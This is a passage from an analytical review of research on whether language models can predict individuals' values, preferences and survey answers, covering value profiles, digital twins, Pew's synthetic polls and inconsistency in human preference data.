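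Many of the profiles also don't describe values in the sense of lasting aims. Typical phrases in the DICES profiles are "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". These describe how someone rates toxicity, so it isn't surprising that they predict that person's other toxicity ratings. The experiment shows that a short text can preserve most of the useful information in a person's past answers, but not that the person's Schwartz values would predict those answers just as well.

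Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups, with one profile per group. They had the decoder predict ratings from each of 100 profiles, searched for the set of profiles that best fitted everyone's earlier ratings, and assigned each person to the best-fitting profile in that set. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information for DICES and 51% for OpinionQA, and eight groups did about as well as giving each person their own profile. For hate speech and ValuePrism, the groups preserved at least 20% but predicted less well than individual profiles.

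In OpinionQA, one of the two main groups was mostly liberal and the other was almost entirely conservative, although the encoder was not given anyone's political leaning. Much of what looked like information about individuals was therefore where they stood on the left-right spectrum. In DICES, the groups cut across all the demographic categories and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language.

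These groups predicted ratings better than the best single demographic category, such as country or religiosity, without dividing people into more groups. But the researchers assigned each person to a group using that person's earlier answers on the same task, and demographic categories don't use that information. The result is a good reason to ask people a few relevant questions instead of guessing from their age or country, but it is weak evidence that the groups reflect deeper values.

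### What a readable profile offers in return

Using a profile instead of the demonstrations loses up to 30% of the information, but the person it describes can read it, object to it and change it. People can also read two hundred past answers, but few could tell from them what a model will conclude.

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the wording of the profiles affects the decoder's predictions in an understandable way. They asked Gemini to match two profiles with their two predictions. In one example, about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the decoder gave a 92% chance of "moral" for a profile that stressed individual liberty and a 94% chance of "immoral" for one that put the collective good first. Gemini matched the pairs correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. However, the researchers made the task easier by choosing the profiles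 with the most different predictions, and a language model did the matching. They left for later work whether people feel that the profiles represent them.

A clear profile can also be wrong. Someone who calls refusing a vaccine immoral may care about vulnerable people, or may think citizens should follow official advice. Both explanations fit the answer, but they lead to different predictions about a protest against an unjust law. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may choose between such explanations arbitrarily.

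*ExpertIVS* (2026) gives an example of how a detailed profile can make a simulated person more convincing. Without a profile, a model's simulated immigrant in Japan explained their views on unwelcome neighbours by a general desire for order. When the model was given a profile, the immigrant became a naturalised citizen born in Brazil who worried about public safety but would admit workers as long as there were jobs. The second explanation is more coherent, but that isn't evidence that a real person would give the same reasons.

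When the aim is only to predict answers, it makes sense to give the model the demonstrations and add a profile if tests show it helps. When people need to inspect or correct what a system assumes about them, a profile may be worth the loss of accuracy. A useful test would be to let people edit their profiles and check whether the decoder then predicts their held-back answers better. If it predicted them worse, the edits might describe who people want to be more than how they answer.

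### Does the model beat the most common answer?

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict a person's answers from their other answers alone. They turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, contains the choices of about 93,000 people, with an average of 242 each. For each of 800 of these people, they gave a model up to 200 of the person's statements and had it predict which statement the person would choose on each of 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions.

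The test has two versions. One mostly offers two opposite statements, such as feeling secure or not feeling secure. The other keeps finer distinctions, such as "very secure" and "quite secure".

| Method | Two-sided statements | Finer statements |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
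| Most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Copying the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

With 200 answers, GPT-4o scored 18 points above chance on the two-sided statements and almost 9 points above its score without any information. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can guide models towards a person's values. But GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower than a program that gives everyone the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models tested, scored 64.7%, which didn't beat this program either.

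GPT-4o's improvement may have little to do with the individual. Without any answers, it lacks information about how people around the world usually answer this survey, and anyone's 200 answers would provide some. Giving it a different person's answers would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning about people in general.

The two simple methods have an advantage because they use other people's answers to the questions they have to predict. To predict Tom's answer by copying similar respondents, the program finds the people in the survey who share the most answers with him and gives the answer that most of them chose. This is impossible for a question that nobody has answered before. A language model can still make a prediction, which is a good reason to use one for new questions. To measure how well it would do on them using the survey, researchers would also have to hold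 back all answers to some questions during training.

Training on the survey raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 54.3% to 74.7% on the two-sided statements. That is about 10 points better than predicting the most common answer, but only one point better than copying the answers of similar respondents. The copying method drew on the whole survey, while the model trained on 1,600 examples per question. When the researchers limited the copying method to 1,600 people, it scored 70.4%. So the trained model's main advantage is that it needs less data.

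The 200 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values from 37.2% to 72.8%, but left it at about 58% on economic values. The survey asks several questions about religion, so the model can often predict whether someone believes in life after death from whether they believe in heaven. A program can therefore do well on the test without measuring the person's values.

### What newer models score

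In 2026 tests, language models still did badly compared with simple predictions from demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. A lookup based on demographics predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted 62.2%. The best language model, a version of Claude Sonnet, tied with the lookup. The models did worse on questions from the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku, for example, scored 17.0% with one prompt, while the lookup scored 38.8%.

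*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tests whether a model can tell apart people from the same country, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within a country, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.027 with people's real answers, while a regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position typically reached 0.210. For questions about social values, the model's correlation was about 0 with every prompt. As the title suggests, a model can predict how Swedes and Hungarians differ on average without being able to predict how one Swede differs from another.

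*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in September 2026. The models used profiles of 93,901 people from the World Values Survey to predict how satisfied each person was with life, from 1 to 10. They largely reproduced the differences between social and economic groups, but their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but the same problem would affect predictions about values, because a model that gives nearly everyone a moderate answer will miss the people with strong opinions.

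These results suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem by themselves, though none shows how a 2026 model would score on IndieValueCatalog with 200 of a person's answers. One reason may be the usual training to follow instructions, which Sorensen found makes models worse at adopting a particular person's judgements. He then trained models on more than 40 datasets in which they had to infer from examples what kind of answer to give. A system he built on this work achieved the best results at the time in predicting individual judgements. Together with the gains from training Llama, this suggests that training on real people's varied answers may matter more than using a larger general model.

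### When preferences change

All these tests treat a person's answers as fixed, but an assistant that someone uses for months may rely on preferences that are out of date. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, first measured how often preferences change. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again at the next survey.

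Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% changed people's preferences, meaning that between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This figure may be too high, because people also change their answers when nothing has happened. Participants whose plans fell through would make a good comparison group, but the estimate doesn't subtract their changes.

The researchers then had language models write six months of conversations for each of 360 invented users. One user likes to discuss questions in a Socratic style but comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but doesn't say in that conversation that her preference has changed. Later, the model being tested must choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

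The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without the conversations. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time on average, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

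Changes in people's preferences explain only a small part of the low scores. Models were on average 2.7 points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had stayed the same. Most of the difficulty is in inferring someone's preferences from long conversations, whether or not they have changed.

A smaller test with newer models better isolates the effect of a change in preference. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could therefore use the new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from the conversations.

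Some of this failure may be sensible caution. In the human data, most events didn't change people's preferences in the way the researchers defined, so an assistant that keeps the old preference after one event will probably be right more often than not. In the benchmark, though, 59% of the questions involve a changed preference. Human annotators chose the intended new preference for 87% of a sample of 60 questions, but the researchers had told them the old preference and shown them the relevant conversation. But caution can't explain all of the failure. In about two-thirds of the histories with a changed preference, users expressed the new preference more often than the old one, and this didn't consistently make the models more accurate.

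Summaries made the problem worse. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 fell to 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered from notes they had taken on the relevant conversations, even though they had been told to record changed preferences. A written profile may lose information in the same way, particularly if its writer leaves out an event that matters only later.

Values should change more slowly than preferences, though they do change. Hanel and colleagues cite a study in which young Europeans gave more weight to conservation values after the 2008 financial crisis. Knowing that the new chief executive values achievement as much as before might help a model predict that she now wants quick, direct advice. Researchers could test this by measuring people's values before a major event and checking whether a model given both the values and the event predicts their new preferences better than one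 given only the event.

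## Predicting answers with simulated people

Some researchers give a language model much more information about a person than a value profile or 200 survey answers. They put a long interview with the person or hundreds of their questionnaire answers into the prompt, tell the model to answer as that person, and ask a new question. The simulated person is called a digital twin. To simulate a survey, a program does this for everyone in a sample and adds up the answers.

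### One person's answers and a population's totals

Digital twins can predict individual answers well and still get a population's totals wrong, or the reverse. Suppose 100 people look identical to the model, and 70 of them support a new law. The best guess for each person is "support", which is right 70% of the time, but adding up these guesses gives 100% support, an error of 30 points. If the model instead picks 70 of the twins at random to answer "support", the total is exactly right, but on average only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the individual predictions are correct.

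An assistant that acts for one user needs the first kind of prediction, and a pollster needs the second. The two kinds conflict unless the model has information that distinguishes supporters from opponents.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, beginning with their life story and asking follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later so the researchers could see how consistently people answer.

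The study became known in 2024 for a figure of 85%. This is the twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it doesn't mean the twins gave the right answer 85% of the time. Twins given only a person's demographics scored about 70% on the same measure.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the figures without dividing them by people's own consistency. The last column of the table shows the figures after that division.

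| Method | Same answer as the person | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

If people change a fifth of their answers within two weeks, partly at random, it is unfair to expect a program to match all of them, so it makes sense to divide the program's accuracy by the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. But the division raises every score by about a quarter, including the scores of methods that ignore the person. Giving everyone the most common answer becomes "75% as accurate as the person", which makes it sound like a fairly good simulation of that person.

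A more informative measure is how much of the gap a method closes between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Twins given demographics close 5% of this gap, those given interviews 50%, and those given both interviews and survey answers 67%. The interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals.

People's own consistency is also not a true upper limit on accuracy. If someone would say yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest, her answers on two random days match 68% of the time. A program that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its accuracy divided by her consistency is 118%. The 92% in the table therefore doesn't mean that the twins captured 92% of what anyone could predict.

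Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The interviews still directly contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and they give some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, whatever their values.

When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it.

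Giving the twins much more information about a person helped them predict survey answers but not choices in the economic games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and those with interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. This is probably the study's most discouraging result for predicting what people do from what they say. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how these translate into behaviour.

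### New questions for the same people

The largest public test of digital twins uses a dataset from Columbia University. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia (2025) reports that 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, taking 2.42 hours on average. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.72 for twins built from these answers, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistently people repeat their own answers.

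Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back to answer new questions, and 1,784 of them took part. The 19 sub-studies covered topics such as online privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it answer the same new questions.

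Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. They divide the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants.

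| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is hard to interpret without the rows below it. Random answers score 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.734. Adding all the person's earlier answers raises that by 0.014, to 0.748. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 is not statistically significant.

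Accuracy can be high even when a program misses every difference between people. Suppose Mia, Tom and Lena answer 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A program that answers 4 for all of them is off by two-thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.889. A program that answers 4, 5 and 6 ranks them correctly but is always one point too high, so its accuracy is only 0.833.

The same thing happened in the study with a question about feeling a lack of control. The full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at identifying who felt less in control, but their answers were hardly any closer to people's own.

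The average correlation of 0.197 is a real improvement over demographics, but it is low. If answers follow a bell curve, comparing two people's twins would correctly show which person gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A program that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone can also do well on that measure.

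To find out whether the model or the earlier answers limited the predictions, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on some participants' real answers to each new question and had it predict the others'. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the variation in these answers may therefore be unpredictable from the 500 earlier ones. By correlation, the twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, a respectable result given that they had been given nobody's answers to the new questions. By accuracy, they only matched XGBoost trained on about 75.

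Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall. The best version used GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers minimized, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model without personal data than to those of the person.
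- **Stereotyping.** Twins with the full data answered much like twins that had only the person's demographics.
- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
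- **Excessive rationality.** Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and fell for fewer of the usual errors of judgement. They did show a well-known bias when the researchers used a classic experiment, which the model had probably read about.

The lack of variation is sometimes appropriate, because a program with little information about someone should guess close to the average. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with the answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. Guessing near the average is sensible for an assistant that has to predict one user's opinion, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the twins as a sample of the population and count how many hold each view.

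Park and colleagues tested their own twins for several of these distortions. Twins given only demographics matched the answers of a model with no personal data 75% of the time and their own person's answers 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than the model (64%). With this extra information, the spread of the twins' answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the spread in people's answers. But it did not make their choices in the economic games less rational.

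### Pew's simulated polls

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, published a test of whether twins could replace the people in its surveys. It made a twin of each participant in three surveys from the first half of 2026, which had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 participants. The main model was Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Pew Research Center, each twin's prompt included the person's demographics, religious attendance, ideology and recent votes, along with 71 answers to an earlier survey about politics and society. GPT-5.1 added a short commentary on the person, written as if by a social scientist. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time and could see its earlier answers.

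Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' totals differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The difference was over 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Group and answer | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| All: Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| All: India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| All: China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
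| Hispanic adults: likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| All: know what the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Democrats: billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Republicans: favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |

An error of 12 points is large for a poll. If 30% of a population gives a certain answer, a poll of nine random people would miss that figure by about 12 points on average. Peng and colleagues made a similar calculation for their study and found that averaging the twins' answers was about as accurate as averaging the answers of 10 real people. Making more twins doesn't help, because they all come from the same model and share its errors.

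Many of the misses look like the example of the 100 people and the new law, because too many twins chose the same answer. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which didn't happen on any question in the real surveys. For example, 11% of Americans think abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the twins did. For most individual opponents of abortion, "illegal in most cases" may well be the better guess. Other misses happened because the model was wrong about what a typical American would say. For example, 77% of the twins said that Canada had been getting weaker, compared with 23% of people.

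The errors were larger within groups than for the public as a whole, where they averaged 12.4 points. They averaged 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.5 for Asian adults and 12.5 for White adults. Some of the difference is probably because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall results.

The gap between Republicans and Democrats was often wider among the simulated twins than among real people. After the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026, 67% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats approved of the American strikes. Among the twins, 93% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats approved.

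Recent events explain some of the errors. The twins put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April, while real approval fell from 37% to 34%. Approval had last been near 46% in Pew's surveys in February 2025, so the model may have relied on old information. But Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) also reports the same average error, 12 points, on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years, so past polls on a question didn't make the model's answers more accurate.

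The choice of model changed the results a good deal. Pew also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1, whose average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 tended to choose extreme answers and Opus moderate ones. In reality, 65% of Trump's 2024 voters strongly approved of him, but the simulated figure was 88% with GPT-5.1 and 46% with Opus. Neither model was better on any particular subject, so a pollster couldn't have known in advance which one to trust on a given question.

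### Why other aggregate predictions succeed

Language models have predicted some aggregate results much better. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. Researchers had shown different texts to randomly chosen groups and compared the groups' answers. GPT-4 simulated how samples of Americans would respond to each text. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of its accuracy.

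GPT-4 is much older than the models Pew used, so newer technology doesn't explain the better result. An experiment measures the difference between groups, which cancels out any error common to both. Suppose 40% of people support a policy after reading a neutral text and 46% after reading a persuasive one, but a model predicts 60% and 75%. By Pew's standard, the model is wrong by 20 and 29 points, but it correctly predicts that the persuasive text increases support.

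The model in this example also predicts an effect of 15 points when the real effect is 6. If it exaggerated every effect by the same factor, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the real effects. Similarly, in the five experiments by Park and colleagues, the best-informed twins predicted effects that had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. Five experiments are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but they show that a model can rank effects well while getting their sizes badly wrong. A charity could use such a ranking to choose between two appeals, but a government could not use it to find out how many people support a law.

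Another project predicted the answers of whole groups without individual interviews or training records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On opinion surveys, its predicted shares differed from the real ones by a total variation distance of 0.061, so about 6% of the answers would have to move to another option to match the real results. If a question had four possible answers and each predicted share was off by 12 points, Pew's average error, the distance would be 0.24.

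The comparison isn't quite fair to Pew's twins, because the European system was tested on the same families of surveys it had learned from. But predicting shares for a group also avoids the problem of the 100 people and the new law, because a system that predicts 70% support doesn't have to decide which 70 people support it. Pew acknowledges that aggregate estimates are generally more accurate, and chose twins to see where and for whom the model goes wrong.

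Elections are another favourable case. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated and real polls in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real ones. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the gap is fairly small. American states vote similarly from one election to the next, and a model can learn these patterns from past results. Comparing the simulated polls with a prediction based only on each state's previous vote would show how much the simulated voters added.

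In an earlier Verasight test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the twins' estimate of Trump's national approval was off by about four points, but errors reached 30 points for small groups and averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents.

The difference in individual predictions between the studies by Park and by Peng probably comes more from the questions than from the twins. Park and colleagues asked people about their lives and opinions, then predicted their answers to a general survey on the same subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality tests and reasoning problems to predict reactions to new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Park and colleagues also count exact matches, while Peng and colleagues give credit for near misses, so 72.8% and 0.748 are not comparable. It would help to ask the same people both sets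 of questions, using the same model and both scoring methods. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that a twin will predict a person's answers well only on subjects close to those the person has already talked about.

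## Testing whether choices between AI answers reveal values

The preference data that developers use to train AI models doesn't show whether people chose an answer for the values it expresses or for its clarity, accuracy or length. If these causes always occur together, collecting more choices of the same kind won't separate them. Suppose the answers that respect the user's independence are always the longer ones, and people choose them 73% of the time. The usual formula for training on preferences gives these answers a one-point lead in score, which could come entirely from independence or entirely from length. A choice between a short answer that respects independence and a long one that doesn't would help distinguish these explanations. People would choose the short answer 73% of the time if only independence matters, and 27% of the time if only length does.

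### The reasons people give

PRISM, a public dataset, contains people's conversations with language models, their scores for the answers, and their written explanations of why they preferred an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes PRISM's 1,500 participants as English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US.

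Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used PRISM to test how often values explain a preference. They picked 200 participants and used their conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most. For each pair of chosen and rejected answers, the language model GPT-5.4 listed up to five principles that each answer endorsed, in order of importance. A program matched each principle to the closest entry in a list of values, gave the first value two points and each of the others one point, and converted the points into shares.

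Suppose the chosen answer stresses honesty first and fairness second, and the rejected one stresses safety first and fairness second. In each answer's profile, the first value gets two-thirds of the points and fairness gets one-third. Two-thirds of the points would have to move to turn one profile into the other, so the distance is 0.67. The researchers also used a second measure that accounts for how similar the values are.

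GPT-5.4 separately labelled the reasons participants gave in their feedback on 775 conversations. Participants could give more than one reason. They cited helpfulness in 55.7% of the feedback, factual accuracy in 29.5%, good writing in 17.4% and agreement with their values in only 11.4%.

If values drove the choices, people should mention them more often when the two answers express very different values. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into four equal groups by the distance between the answers' values. From the most similar pairs to the most different, 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of the feedback mentioned values. The first group is clearly lower, but with roughly 190 conversations in each group, the differences among the other three could easily be chance. So people mention values more when the answers differ in values, but a large difference seems to matter no more than a moderate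 one. This may be partly because the scoring gives a pair the maximum distance when one answer expresses a value and the other expresses none, even if the two don't conflict.

The 11.4% includes only people who said that values mattered, but values may have influenced others too. Someone who calls an answer "helpful" may mean that it left the decision to her, and some people want accuracy because they care about honesty for its own sake. Still, a developer who assumes that every choice in these conversations shows support for the chosen answer's values would often be wrong. Everyday requests about recipes or spreadsheets probably reveal even less about values.

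### One answer can serve several values

Yao and colleagues also built their own dataset, Re³Culture. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore selected realistic questions, ranked the values that mattered for each one, and then wrote an answer.

Two participants from Singapore said, in almost the same words, that neighbours should not pressure people to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. But one had ranked educating people with facts as their top value, followed by using resources responsibly, while the other had ranked people's freedom to choose how they live first. They might well disagree about a legal limit on air conditioning, but their answers to this question would not show it. The researchers searched for pairs with similar answers and different values, so such examples show that people with different values can give similar answers, but not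 how often they do.

The participants also filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers used it to predict which of two values a person would rank higher on a given question. These predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also varied by topic. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about their own life choices.

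The 53% may understate the connection, because a language model had to fit each value participants named into one of Schwartz's 10 categories. But the figure suggests that a choice can reveal which value mattered to someone in one conversation without showing which values matter to them in general.

### What a model infers from someone's choices

A language model given a person's choices also has to infer what those choices have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and who all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learns what the patient values will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learns only the specialty will recommend more family doctors.

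To test whether choices between AI answers reveal values, the researchers combined 11 values with 20 superficial features, such as formal or informal forms of address. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as avoiding harm, and five come from Schwartz. GPT-4o suggested features, and online raters helped select those that people consider shallow and in which neither option is obviously better.

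A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user made between two AI tools. The user always prefers the same value, and that value always comes with the same feature. The test question then swaps the features:

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm; adapts to the user (always chosen) | Corrects past errors; never adapts |
| Test question | Avoids harm; never adapts | Corrects past errors; adapts to the user |

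The model predicts which tool the user would choose in the test question. Picking the first means it followed the value, and picking the second means it followed the feature.

Nine models followed the underlying value in 30% of about 105,000 answers, and every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The rate was 31% with five examples and 30% with 40. Having the models reason before answering lowered the rate to 25%. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

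Two experiments showed that people could recognise the values the tool descriptions were meant to express. In the first, participants learned which of two values a user preferred, then predicted which tool the user would choose. They predicted the tool with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the second, participants learned which combination of value and feature each tool was supposed to have, and matched the descriptions to the combinations correctly in 98% of 210 trials.

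But people in both experiments already knew the values. They didn't have to infer a value from a series of choices, as the models did, so we don't know whether people would score above 50% on the test itself. The test also has no right answer in the ordinary sense, because the examples support both explanations equally, so a score of 30% shows which explanation the models favour.

The 33% is more worrying because the instruction left no doubt about which explanation to use. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models did well on the two human experiments, where the prompt named the values, so their main difficulty seems to be working out which value a set of choices has in common.

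The tested models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The tested models also read the choices in a prompt, whereas a reward model trains on many thousands of choices. A reward model could learn differently, but its training data would have the same ambiguity if a value always appeared with the same feature.

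### Choices without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no preference when they choose, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when an interviewer asked them the same political question again months later. People answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and raters of AI answers may do the same.

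In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed this case and 24 others to the lack of any real opinion.

The researchers classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive. These classifications depend on the researchers' view of which subjects people can have opinions about.

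The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, so some of the other differences may be reasonable. The paper also reports a rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often people change their minds about the same answer.

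Random inconsistency weakens the evidence in preference data but doesn't reverse it. If people with a real opinion choose the more honest answer 75% of the time, and 30% of all choices are coin flips, the more honest answer is chosen 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5% of the time overall. With enough data, a reward model could still learn that people prefer honesty. Inconsistency does more damage when it depends on something like wording, because a model can then learn to prefer certain wording.

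Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

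Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. Raters who were more consistent than the median also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so treating all raters alike makes the labels more lenient.

But this measure of inconsistency starts from how much a person's scores vary across different requests on the same theme, not from repeated questions. Suppose Ana gives every request about cruelty to animals about 90, while Ben gives the mild ones 30 and the graphic ones 95. Ben's scores vary more, but he may simply be making finer distinctions. The researchers adjust for how each person uses the scale in general, but this may not fully solve the problem. Some close verdicts would also change if they removed the same number of raters at random. The 18.6% therefore shows that the labels depend heavily on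 who rates, but not whether the remaining raters' labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Do users disagree about which model is best?

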